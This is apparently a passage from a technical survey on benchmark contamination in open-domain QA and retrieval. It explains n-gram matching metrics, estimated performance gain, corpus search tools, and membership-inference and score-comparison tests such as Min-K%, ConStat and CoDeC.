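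Newer retrievers still seem to do best on what they trained on. In *HAKARI-Bench*, the embedding model BGE-M3 ranks tenth overall but first of 38 systems on a test drawn from MIRACL, a multilingual dataset whose training data it had used. Average scores on the 35 component benchmarks differ by more than 50 points. *HAKARI-Bench* attributes this to fields that the models had not learned, which is too strong because some of the tests may just be harder. Wei, Han and Yang, in *Adapting General-Purpose Embedding Models to Private Datasets Using Keyword-based Retrieval*, report that general-purpose models are less effective on private data such as company documents, which often contain specialist vocabulary.

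An older experiment measured the loss for a complete system. *Towards Better Generalization in Open-Domain Question Answering by Mitigating Context Memorization* (2024) tested Atlas-XL, whose retriever and reader were trained together, on biomedical questions. The system scored 41.2% after training on Natural Questions and 69.7% after training on biomedical questions. The experiment doesn't separate the retriever's share of the 28.5-point gap from the reader's.

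Private test sets would give a cleaner measure, because developers can't train on them. RTEB, a retrieval benchmark launched in 2025, combines public and private datasets so that a large drop from public to private scores can reveal overfitting. However, MTEB has temporarily removed the column of private scores from its *RTEB Multilingual* leaderboard.

### Search agents trained on the benchmarks

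Search-R1 and many of its successors are trained to search using questions from datasets that are also used to test them. Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 on the merged training splits of Natural Questions and HotpotQA and treated the other five datasets as unfamiliar. The table shows how many points each 7B version gained over the untuned model with a single retrieval step.

| Dataset | In the training data | Instruction-tuned version | Base version |
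|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Yes | +4.4 | +13.1 |
| TriviaQA | No | +2.5 | +5.3 |
| PopQA | No | +0.5 | +6.5 |
| HotpotQA | Yes | +7.1 | +13.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | No | +17.9 | +14.7 |
| MuSiQue | No | +8.8 | +13.8 |
| Bamboogle | No | +16.0 | +22.4 |

If the agents were mostly memorizing repeated questions, their gains should be concentrated on the two training datasets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. But HotpotQA shows the smallest gain of the four datasets whose questions need several facts, so the agents must have learned something that transfers. On the simpler questions, though, both versions gained most on Natural Questions, as they would if repeats or familiar answer wording had helped. *Beyond the limitation of a single query* (2025), which counts the same two datasets as familiar, found that its agent improved more on unfamiliar datasets (5.2%) than on familiar ones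 (3.0%). Lewis and colleagues did not examine HotpotQA, so their study can't show how many of its questions repeat.

Comparisons between agents are less reliable, because each may have trained on different benchmarks. Li and colleagues list HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA as the training data for R1-Searcher. Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared it with the base version of Search-R1 in *DeepResearcher*, using a language model to judge the answers. R1-Searcher scored higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA (65.8% to 47.9%), and Search-R1 scored higher on Natural Questions (60.0% to 52.3%). Each did better on the dataset that only it had trained on. But R1-Searcher searched the web while Search-R1 searched a local copy of Wikipedia, which could also explain the differences.

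Training on these splits can also reward an agent for answering from memory. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, sampled 9,000 training questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. For 3,321 of them, the usual 2018 copy of Wikipedia lacked gold evidence. An agent trained with Search-R1's method still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once. It answered 831 correctly at every attempt, and these did not affect training because the method learns from differences between attempts at the same question. The other 866, nearly 10% of the training set, did affect training, and the researchers suspect that the agent was often answering them from memory. Some answers may have come from other pages that stated the fact. Adding the missing documents before training raised scores by 2 to 6 points, more than the choice of training algorithm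 did.

Some developers remove training questions that a model can already answer. Zheng and colleagues asked their base model each question ten times without search and dropped the question if any response contained the correct answer. They kept 80,000 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025) applied a similar filter with five attempts and kept 17,000 questions from a similar mix. These filters make the agent search during training, but they don't compare the training questions with the test questions. A paraphrase of a test question passes if the model doesn't yet know the answer, and the agent may then learn that answer during training.

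## Searching a training corpus for test questions

Researchers who have a model's training text can check directly for leaked test questions by searching the text for them. The usual method is n-gram matching, which looks for runs of $n$ consecutive tokens that appear in both a question and the training text. Searching for runs instead of whole questions also finds partial copies.

### Matching one question

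In this example, the question is "Who wrote the novel The Eagle Has Landed?", each word is one token, and $n$ is 4. Real searches mostly use runs of 8 to 13 tokens.

1. Normalise the question by lowercasing it and removing punctuation, which leaves eight tokens: who wrote the novel the eagle has landed.
2. Cut it into overlapping runs of four tokens. There are five, from "who wrote the novel" to "the eagle has landed".
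3. Look up each run in the training text.
4. Turn the matches into a contamination score between 0 (no overlap) and 1 (complete overlap).
5. Flag the question as contaminated if its score exceeds a chosen threshold.

Suppose a test question is "Who wrote the novel The Eagle Has Landed?" The training text doesn't contain the whole question, but one page asks "Who wrote the novel Dracula?" and another begins "The Eagle Has Landed is a 1976 film". Of the question's five four-word runs, only the first and last match. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, compared four ways of scoring such matches, which give widely different results for this example.

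| Metric | Score | Result for this example |
|---|---|---|
| NGRAM-MATCH | Share of the runs that match | 2 of 5 = 0.4 |
| TOKEN-MATCH | Share of the tokens that lie in any matching run | 8 of 8 = 1.0 |
| TOKEN-EXTEND | The same share, after extending each match as far as it goes in both directions | 8 of 8 = 1.0 |
| LONGEST-MATCH | Share of the tokens that lie in the single longest match | 4 of 8 = 0.5 |

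A real copy of the question would score 1.0 on all four metrics. With a threshold of 0.6, TOKEN-MATCH and TOKEN-EXTEND would flag the question because of fragments from two different pages. Singh and colleagues designed LONGEST-MATCH to avoid this. The other three follow checks that OpenAI, Google and Meta had run on their own models.

TOKEN-EXTEND and LONGEST-MATCH skip the normalisation step but can allow a few substituted tokens. If they allow one substitution, a page containing "Who wrote the book The Eagle Has Landed?" matches the whole test question. An inserted word, as in "the bestselling novel", still ends the match.

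### Estimated performance gain

A match affects a benchmark's score only if it helped the model answer. To estimate how much it helped, researchers compare the score on the whole benchmark with the score on the questions that the metric did not flag (the clean part). The difference is the estimated performance gain (EPG):

$$\text{EPG} = S_{\text{all}} - S_{\text{clean}} = f\,(S_{\text{flagged}} - S_{\text{clean}})$$

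where $S$ is accuracy and $f$ is the share of questions flagged. The second form follows because the overall score is a weighted average of the two parts. EPG is therefore large only if the metric flags many questions and the model does much better on them.

Singh and colleagues divide EPG by its standard error to get a z-score:

$$z = \frac{\text{EPG}}{\sigma / \sqrt{N_{\text{clean}}}}$$

where $N_{\text{clean}}$ is the number of clean questions and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the per-question scores on the whole benchmark. If each answer is simply right or wrong, $\sigma = \sqrt{S_{\text{all}}(1 - S_{\text{all}})}$. By convention, a z-score above about 2 counts as significant.

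For example, suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly (50%). A metric flags 400 of the questions as contaminated, and the model answers 260 of those correctly (65%). It answers 240 of the 600 clean questions correctly (40%). The EPG is 50 − 40 = 10 points. The standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{600}$, or about 2 points, so $z$ is about 4.9.

If the metric had flagged only 20 questions and the model had again answered 65% of them correctly, the EPG would have been 0.3 points and $z$ would have been 0.2. So few leaked questions can't produce a significant result, even if the model memorized all of them.

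Researchers must also choose a threshold. A low threshold flags questions with trivial overlaps, and a high one misses real leaks. In ConTAM (Contamination Threshold Analysis Method), Singh and colleagues try every threshold and keep the one with the highest z-score, separately for each model and benchmark. The method's weakness is that the highest of many z-scores will sometimes exceed 2 by chance.

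### Results for TriviaQA and Natural Questions

Singh and colleagues tested 13 benchmarks on seven models from two families. Four were Llama 1 models from Meta, with 7 to 65 billion weights, and three were Pythia models, with 1.4 to 12 billion. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, a public text collection, and the Llama 1 models on a different corpus. The contamination metrics worked best when a match required a run of eight tokens with no substitutions, and a single occurrence in the training text was enough.

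The table shows how many of the seven models had a significant EPG on each dataset, and the average z-score of those that did.

| Metric | TriviaQA: models | TriviaQA: average z | Natural Questions: models | Natural Questions: average z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGRAM-MATCH | 6 | 4.5 | 2 | 2.3 |
| TOKEN-MATCH | 5 | 5.1 | 2 | 2.4 |
| TOKEN-EXTEND | 7 | 5.4 | 1 | 2.6 |
| LONGEST-MATCH | 7 | 4.9 | 1 | 2.6 |

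On TriviaQA, all seven models had a significant gain under both LONGEST-MATCH and TOKEN-EXTEND. The gain was moderate. The largest Llama model gained less than 10 points on TriviaQA, but 10 or more on five other benchmarks. On Natural Questions, only one or two models had a significant gain, with z-scores so close to 2 that chance could explain them.

The TriviaQA result may partly reflect fact exposure rather than question leakage. Singh and colleagues describe the dataset as questions about a supplied context. If they included that context in the text they matched, some items counted as contaminated because a source article was in the training data. For Natural Questions, they used only the questions.

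Developers' own checks have found that contamination has little effect on scores for TriviaQA or Natural Questions. For GPT-3, OpenAI flagged a question if it shared a single run of words with the training data, 10 words long for TriviaQA and 11 for Natural Questions. For Llama 3, Meta flagged a question if enough of its tokens lay in eight-token runs that also appeared in the training data. Meta chose the threshold that gave the largest significant estimated performance gain from contamination.

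| Model | Dataset | Questions flagged | EPG (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | TriviaQA | 17% | −0.1 |
| GPT-3 | Natural Questions | 1.4% | +0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Natural Questions | 52% | +1.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | Natural Questions | 52% | +0.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | Natural Questions | 52% | +0.8 |

The share of Natural Questions flagged rose from 1.4% to 52% between the two checks. The checks used different training corpora, but much of the increase probably came from matching shorter runs of tokens. On PIQA, a test of physical reasoning, Singh and colleagues found that 34% of examples had some match when they looked for runs of ten tokens, and 68% when they looked for runs of eight.

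Meta concluded that the overlap had virtually no effect on Natural Questions. The 405B model scored only about 1.5 points higher on the flagged questions than on the others (the EPG divided by 0.52, the share flagged). On PIQA, Meta flagged a similar share (55%), but the same model's EPG was 8.1 points, which implies that it scored nearly 15 points higher on flagged examples than on clean ones.

A near-zero EPG does not prove that no questions leaked. The matches may have been harmless fragments, or the model may have known the answers from other text. The clean part may also contain leaked questions that the search missed. If the model remembers those too, it scores equally high on both parts and the EPG is near zero.

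### Why short factual questions are hard to match

Matching works best on long, distinctive text, and these questions are short. Singh and colleagues found that TOKEN-MATCH thresholds of 0.35 and 0.40 worked best for Natural Questions. A single eight-token match exceeds a threshold of 0.40 in any question with fewer than 20 tokens. Most search queries are shorter than that, so in practice the metric flags a question if the corpus contains any eight-token run from it. That run may be most of the question or just a common phrase. Requiring a longer run avoids matches on common phrases but misses any copy with a changed word near the middle.

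Searching by characters has the same problem. Xu and colleagues, who built the search tool Infini-gram mini, cut each benchmark question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and called the question "dirty" if at least 80% of the strings appeared in the corpus. The question about Higgins has only 41 characters, so it is too short to contain one of these strings. Xu and colleagues also found that 1% to 3% of the dirty questions were false matches, caused by very short questions. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?" matched a line in an unrelated dialogue.

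Even a correct match may not include the answer, and a model learns very little from a copy of a trivia question without its answer. Many searches don't check whether the answer is there. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes a search of four corpora for runs of 13 words from 303,139 items in 12 benchmarks. The researchers matched each item's passage, question and answer options but left out the field that gives the correct answer.

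Searching for shared runs of words also misses paraphrases, such as the two Natural Questions items about who played Pink. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* states that a model can't have memorized test items if its training pool has no overlap with the benchmark. This is too strong if "overlap" means a shared run of 13 words. Searching by vector similarity can find reworded questions (semantic duplicates), but it missed too many similar texts in a small trial by Singh and colleagues. They also point out that it has trouble distinguishing a leaked question from ordinary text about the same fact.

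The most serious problem is that EPG only measures a correlation. The flagged questions may be easier for reasons unrelated to leakage. OpenAI suspected this with PIQA. GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the clean part, but a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorize, showed a similar drop.

ConTAM is especially prone to this error because it treats a higher EPG as a sign of a better metric, and a metric can get a higher EPG by picking out easy questions. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the risk but think such a metric is unlikely to do well across many benchmarks. That defence is weaker for trivia because web pages repeat phrases about famous people and works more often, so questions about them are more likely to match by accident, and models are also more likely to answer them correctly.

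### Searching for facts instead of questions

Researchers can measure how much popularity matters by counting how often the training text mentions each fact. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) did this for Natural Questions and TriviaQA by counting the training documents that mention both the question's main entity and the answer entity. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

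The search uses entity linking, in which software matches names in a text to entries in a database, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as the same person. Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The researchers then ran the software on each question together with all its accepted answers. If a question named several entities, they used the one that appeared most often alongside the answer. They dropped questions whose entities never appeared alongside the answer, because these were probably linking errors. The results therefore don't cover facts that are truly absent from the training text.

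A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying where Dante was born. The researchers read one counted document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information. The count is therefore a noisy measure of how often the corpus states a fact, but it is useful for comparing questions whose counts differ by factors of ten or a hundred.

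Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around 10 and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Most TriviaQA questions had between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents. Natural Questions showed a similar trend, with lower accuracy overall. Larger models did better, and on TriviaQA questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model.

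Kandpal and colleagues also checked whether questions about rare facts are just harder. Human annotators, who could read the relevant Wikipedia page, were most accurate on the Natural Questions items with the fewest relevant documents. The models therefore struggled with these questions because they lacked knowledge, not because of the wording. Removing the relevant documents and retraining a model lowered its accuracy on the affected questions, which suggests the link between document count and accuracy is partly causal.

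These differences are large enough to produce a significant EPG even if no questions leaked. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions about popular facts, of which a model answers 55%, and 500 about rare facts, of which it answers 25%. None of the questions leaked, but a metric flags 60% of the popular ones and 20% of the rare ones because of accidental matches.

| | Popular facts | Rare facts | Total | Correct | Accuracy |
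|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 100 | 400 | 190 | 47.5% |
| Clean | 200 | 400 | 600 | 210 | 35.0% |
| All | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 400 | 40.0% |

The EPG is 5 points and $z$ is 2.5. With the 11,313 questions of the open TriviaQA test set and the same proportions, $z$ would be about 8, higher than the average of 4.9 that Singh and colleagues found with LONGEST-MATCH. The flagging rates here are invented, so this example shows only that popularity could have caused their result.

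Popularity could also explain how the gain varied with model size. On TriviaQA, larger Pythia models gained more than smaller ones, but larger Llama models gained less. Singh and colleagues suggest that the larger Llama models had less room to improve. Popularity alone might produce the same pattern. A weak model answers few questions correctly about either popular or rare facts, and a very strong one answers many of both, so the gap in accuracy would be widest for models in between.

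Counting entities doesn't separate leakage from popularity either. A quiz page that asks who wrote *The Eagle Has Landed* and answers "Jack Higgins" mentions both entities, so it adds to the count just as an encyclopedia article does. Separating the two would require searching for both the question's wording and its entities. Researchers could then compare flagged and clean questions that have similar numbers of relevant documents.

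The search needs a further adjustment for HotpotQA because a model can combine facts from separate texts. For the question about Andrew Wood's former band, counting documents that mention both Mother Love Bone and Malfunkshun would miss texts that each supply only one of the two facts.

### Open corpora and search tools

Searches like these used to require a separate large computing job for each study. Infini-gram, a search engine released in 2024, makes them quick by using a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted by the text that follows it. All copies of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so the software can find and count them without reading the whole corpus. Public indexes cover the Pile and the roughly 4-trillion-token pretraining corpus of OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI.

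According to *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026), a query takes about 30 milliseconds. At that speed, one exact lookup for each of the 22,328 questions in the usual test sets of Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA would take about 11 minutes. The number of matches would be a minimum, because the search misses copies that differ by as little as a curly quotation mark or a moved line break. OLMo 2's index also omits data from a short final stage of pretraining. A count of zero may mean that the query failed, so researchers should test the search with a phrase they know is in the corpus.

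A suffix array is several times the size of the text. Xu and colleagues' Infini-gram mini uses a compressed index only 44% of the text's size, which let them search 46 terabytes. The compression makes it impractical to search for two names that occur near each other, so the tool is suited to finding questions but not facts. The original infini-gram can do both, but *Counting Clues* (2025) notes that it finds two terms together only if they are within 1,000 tokens of each other, and that its counts are estimates when a term occurs more than 500,000 times.

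Xu and colleagues found 2.7% of SQuAD passages in one early-2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 33.0% in the next. Finding few or no test passages in one corpus is therefore weak evidence that a model trained on another has not seen them, even if both corpora come from the web.

*Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) reports n-gram matches between speech training data and spoken versions of TriviaQA and WebQuestions. One training sample that matched a TriviaQA question contains a request for the definition of "vitreous", followed by an explanation of the word's origin and meanings. Text like this looks more like a study aid than a copied test set, but a model could still learn the answer to a trivia question from it.

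*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that starts from a model's output, rather than a test question, and finds training documents that share its exact wording. The tool looks for the longest matching spans and ranks the documents by keyword similarity. This could help find the source of a full-sentence answer, but a bare answer such as "Jack Higgins" appears in too many documents to identify its source.

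Rewording is a problem here too. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming the variables and functions. OLMoTrace beat a rival method on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower on a measure of how highly each method ranked the true source. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many documents shared. Paraphrasing a sentence would probably have the same effect.

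For these benchmarks, work on counting facts in a pretraining corpus has advanced more than work on searching the corpus for test questions. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, used infini-gram to decide when a model should retrieve documents. Their system does so if the question's entities are rare in OLMo 2's pretraining corpus, or if the model's draft answer links two entities that never occur within 1,000 tokens of each other in that corpus. They tested it on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA.

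| OLMo 2 7B, exact match (%) | No retrieval | One retrieval step | Retrieval guided by counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 22.6 | 29.7 | 35.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 20.1 | 23.7 | 32.7 |

The improvement suggests that corpus counts help predict what a model can't answer from memory. But it may not be due to the counts alone, because the guided system can also retrieve several times and rewrite its draft. Min and colleagues point out that finding two names together is weaker evidence than never finding them together. If they never occur together, the model probably had no basis for linking them, but if they do, the text may state some other relation. The search also treats "NYC" and "New York City" as different names, which makes some known facts look absent.

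Counts from one model's training corpus seem to carry over to other models. Min and colleagues used OLMo 2's corpus as a stand-in for the undisclosed training data of Qwen2.5-32B, and their system beat the best alternative by 14.1 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 3.0 on HotpotQA. Kandpal and colleagues found that ranking TriviaQA questions by number of relevant documents gave nearly the same order in five text collections, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. An open corpus can therefore give a rough idea of which facts a closed model has probably seen often, but it can't show whether the model's training data contained a particular test question, since a quiz page may be in one corpus and missing from another.

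Other researchers have made the counts more precise. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counts pairs of names within the token sequences that an OLMo model received in training. These counts were about 6% lower than counts over whole documents, because developers split long documents, which can separate the two names. *LMEnt* (2025) provides a 3.6-billion-token training corpus with 400 million labelled mentions of 7.3 million entities. The labels cover indirect mentions such as pronouns, which a search for names would miss. The researchers use the labels to group PopQA questions by how often subject and answer occur together.

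*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) measured factual recall at six checkpoints of an OLMo model. The probability of recalling a fact rose roughly with the logarithm of its frequency in the corpus. This pattern appeared early in pretraining and grew stronger. Exposure to the facts in a benchmark is therefore a matter of degree, and a single percentage of "contaminated" questions does not capture most of the variation in what the model is likely to remember.

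## Testing for exposure when the training data is closed

The developers of most leading models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it for test questions. Researchers instead look for signs of exposure in the model's behaviour. The main tests differ in the access they require and in whether their results can show that a model has seen a question, rather than that it knows the fact being asked about.

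| Test | What the researcher needs | Can it tell a leaked question from a known fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability (such as Min-K%) | The probability that the model gives each token | Rarely |
| Order | Token probabilities and the dataset in its published order | Yes, if the dataset leaked in that order |
| Completion | The model's written output | Yes, if the model produces test questions it was not shown |
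| ConStat | Scores on two benchmarks, for the model and a set of others | Yes, for the benchmark as a whole, if comparable new questions exist |
| CoDeC | Token probabilities | Partly, because training on similar questions also raises the score |

### Token-probability tests

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Training raises these probabilities for the training text, so a text that the model finds unusually predictable may have been part of it. Membership inference means guessing whether a text was a "member" of the training data.

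The simplest test uses the model's loss, which is the average negative log-probability of all the tokens. Min-K% averages only the least likely tokens, on the theory that an unseen text usually contains a few surprising words. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, define the score of a text $x$ as

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{x_i \in M} -\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

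where $M$ is the $k$% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. A low score suggests that the text is a member.

In a trivia question, $M$ is small. "Who wrote the novel The Eagle Has Landed?" has about ten tokens, so with $k$ = 20 the score depends on two of them, perhaps "novel" and "Eagle". A model trained on a lot of text about the book will assign "Eagle" a higher probability even if the question was not in its training data. Adding the answer to the text makes this problem worse, because a model that has learned the fact will also assign "Jack Higgins" a high probability.

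### Near-chance results on pretraining data

These tests also do badly on longer texts. Duan and colleagues tried Min-K% and four similar tests on the Pythia models, whose training corpus, the Pile, has a held-out portion they never saw. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text looks more like training data than a randomly chosen held-out text. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Except on computer code, no test exceeded 0.6.

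Duan and colleagues showed how earlier studies could have obtained their better results. On Wikipedia text, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.517 for the largest model. The AUC rose to 0.719 when they replaced the held-out articles with ones created after August 2023, over three years later than the training articles, because the test was then partly detecting the age of the text.

Two factors may explain the poor results. Models train on most of their text only about once, which leaves little trace, and text outside the training data overlaps heavily with text in it. In held-out Wikipedia articles, about a third of the seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data.

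The tests also miss reworded copies. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in training texts with similar ones and set a threshold that flagged 10% of unseen texts. The loss test flagged only 2.3% of the altered Wikipedia texts, a lower rate than for text the model had never seen. A paraphrased test question would probably go undetected too.

Later work has mostly confirmed the objection for single texts. *CheckMIABench* (2026) compared text from before and after a late point in Pythia's training, and Min-K% had an AUC of 0.489 to 0.502, which is about chance. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and Shumailov (2025) used an attack that needs much more computation because it trains many reference models for comparison. It worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*,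 Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue that membership inference works on language models only if it pools evidence from many documents.

The best evidence on pooling comes from a randomized experiment by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), reported in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, randomly chose one document from each pair, and inserted it when they reran a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B. Topic and date therefore could not explain a difference between the inserted documents and those left out.

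After one exposure, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.527. Comparing the model with an official version trained without the inserted documents raised the AUC to 0.767, so the exposure had left a trace. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, this comparison identified only 3.8% of members. The detection rate rose from 6% for arXiv papers inserted once to 79% for those inserted eight times, although the second figure is based on only about 100 pairs.

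Pooling matched pairs made it much easier to detect that a collection had been in the training data. With the same comparison model, 13 pairs gave an 80% chance of detection. Outsiders would not have that model, and would need 87 pairs to reach the same chance using the published checkpoint from before the final stage of training.

A benchmark's thousands of questions provide enough pairs, but it is hard to find unseen questions that match them. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, training on other arXiv papers made even papers that were never inserted more predictable, by 0.042 nats per token (a unit of log-probability). Inserting a paper added only another 0.023. Similarly, a model trained on many quiz pages might find all trivia questions more predictable, including ones it had never seen.

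*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* covers texts closer to the length of a trivia question. It tested sentences of 10 to 16 words from six novels and counted their exact copies in the training corpus. The loss test had an AUC of 0.60 and did no better on sentences with hundreds of copies than on those with fewer than ten. On twelve famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, the AUC was 0.83. But famous lines are common in every large corpus, so the study could not separate the effect of exposure from whatever else makes a line famous, and trivia questions about popular subjects have the same problem.

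The study also casts doubt on testing for exposure by checking whether a model prefers the original wording of a test question to an edited copy. OLMo 2 models assigned a higher probability to the original sentence than to a version with one word changed in over 90% of pairs. The margin was about the same whether the original had appeared in the training data once or a hundred times, so the models were mostly responding to the author's better choice of word.

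### Order and completion tests

The order test looks for a leaked dataset instead of a leaked question. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, describe a version by Oren and colleagues, which compares the model's loss on a dataset in its published order with its loss on shuffled copies. If the published order is arbitrary, a model that never saw the dataset has no reason to prefer it. With $m$ shuffled copies, of which $b$ are at least as probable as the original, the chance of a result this extreme is

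$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + m}$$

If the published order is more probable than all of 99 shuffled copies, $p$ is 0.01.

Factual knowledge can't make a model favor the published order of the questions. Having learned who wrote *The Eagle Has Landed* doesn't help a model predict which question comes next in the TriviaQA file. But the test would miss a question that leaked through a quiz page, or a dataset that the developer shuffled before training. It can also give a false positive if the file groups related questions together, because even a model that never saw the file may then assign the published order a higher probability. A positive result shows that the dataset leaked, but not which answers the model memorized.

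Completion tests need only the model's written output. Zawalski and colleagues report that Golchin and Surdeanu found models that could recreate a benchmark's questions when given only its name. For short factual questions, the choice of what the model must complete matters, because it may be able to fill the gap from general knowledge. Given "Who wrote the novel The Eagle", a model that knows the book can add "Has Landed?" without having seen the question. Asking the model to fill in a hidden answer has the same problem, since that is a closed-book test of whether it knows the answer.

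*Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) has a similar weakness. It infers that a model was trained on a document if the model correctly answers multiple-choice questions about it. The experiments used models fine-tuned on the documents, which is much heavier exposure than pretraining. On a trivia benchmark, a correct answer would not show where the model learned the fact.

Producing a different test question word for word is much stronger evidence of exposure, because a model can't work out from the facts alone which questions the benchmark's writers chose. Qin and colleagues used this kind of test and found little sign that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had memorized TriviaQA's test set.

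### Comparing scores with ConStat

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, define contamination by its effect. They call a model contaminated if it does better on a benchmark than its score on a similar reference benchmark would predict. The test works as follows:

1. Choose a reference benchmark, such as a reworded version of the original or a set of new questions of the same kind.
2. Run a group of other models (20 in their study) on both benchmarks and fit a curve $H$ that converts a reference score into an expected score on the original.
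3. Run the suspect model on both and calculate $\delta = S_{\text{original}} - H(S_{\text{reference}})$.
4. Resample the models and questions many times to check whether $\delta$ could be due to chance.

In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. The curve predicts 37% on the original, which is harder, but the model scores 72%, so $\delta$ is 35 points.

Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned models on benchmark questions to check whether ConStat could detect the contamination. With new questions as the reference, ConStat detected 98% of the contaminated models. The best rival method detected 71%, even with thresholds tuned on questions known to be clean. ConStat's estimates of score inflation were also close to the true values ($r^2$ = 0.94). Among well-known models, the estimated inflation was 8 points for Mistral-7B on GSM8K (school maths) and 7 points for Llama-3-70B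 on ARC (science). The other two benchmarks were MMLU (general knowledge) and HellaSwag (common sense), so the results may not apply to open trivia questions.

For factual questions, the test's usefulness depends on the reference benchmark. Reworded versions of the original questions help little because most models that learned an answer from the leaked question can still answer them, as can models that learned it from an article. New questions about other facts are more informative because broad knowledge raises scores on both benchmarks, whereas leakage raises only the score on the original.

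This comparison could settle the uncertainty about DeepSeek's closed-book score of 36.65%. Suppose again that a share $\ell$ of the questions leaked, and that the model answers a share $a_\ell$ of those and $a_u$ of the rest. If the new questions are equally difficult, its score on them estimates $a_u$, and the difference is

$$A - a_u = \ell\,(a_\ell - a_u)$$

The difference would be about zero if nothing leaked, and about 18 points if 22% of the questions leaked and the model had memorized all of them.

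The new questions must also cover facts as well known as those in the original benchmark. If they were about more popular subjects, a model that knew obscure subjects unusually well would look contaminated. ConStat also measures inflation relative to the other models, so it would miss any inflation that they all share. Most of them may have seen Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA too.

### CoDeC

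Zawalski and colleagues introduced CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), which tests whether a model can still learn from a dataset. Adding an example from an unfamiliar dataset to the prompt usually makes the next example easier to predict, because it shows the format, style and vocabulary. A model trained on the dataset has already learned these. The researchers argue that the extra example also disrupts the model's recall of the memorized text, so its confidence falls.

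To apply CoDeC to TriviaQA, a researcher would measure the average log-probability of the tokens in one question, put another TriviaQA question in front of it, and measure again. For a question $x_i$ and a randomly chosen companion $x'$, the change is

$$\Delta(x_i) = \log p(x_i \mid x') - \log p(x_i)$$

and the dataset's score is the percentage of its $N$ items for which confidence falls:

$$S = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\Delta(x_i) < 0]$$

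Zawalski and colleagues ignored the first ten tokens of each item, because the switch from one text to the next distorts their probabilities, and averaged $\Delta$ over five random companions. They used 1,000 items per dataset but found that 100 gave fairly stable scores.

In a validation on 13 models with known training data, nearly all the datasets used in training scored above 80%, and nearly all the unseen ones scored below 60%. The method's AUC for telling seen from unseen datasets was 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K%.

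This result is less impressive than it looks because the comparison has the flaw Duan and colleagues identified. The unseen datasets were all newer than the training data, and many contained a different kind of text, such as maths problems rather than Wikipedia articles. Min-K% also did far better here than in matched tests, which suggests the datasets were easier to tell apart, although pooling 1,000 items would also have helped.

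The fine-tuning experiments are more convincing. Training a model on a dataset raised the dataset's CoDeC score above 90% in every case, even if the score had been low before. Qwen2.5 is another good check, because Alibaba trained it on GSM8K's training split but removed from it questions that overlapped heavily with the test split. The two splits contain the same kind of problem, so topic doesn't explain the difference between their scores.

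| Model | CoDeC score on GSM8K training split | CoDeC score on GSM8K test split |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45% | 11% |

The table also shows that a low score can't rule out contamination in a large model. The 72B model trained on the same split but scored only 45%, which is in the range that Zawalski and colleagues treat as showing no contamination. They suggest that larger models rely less on memorization.

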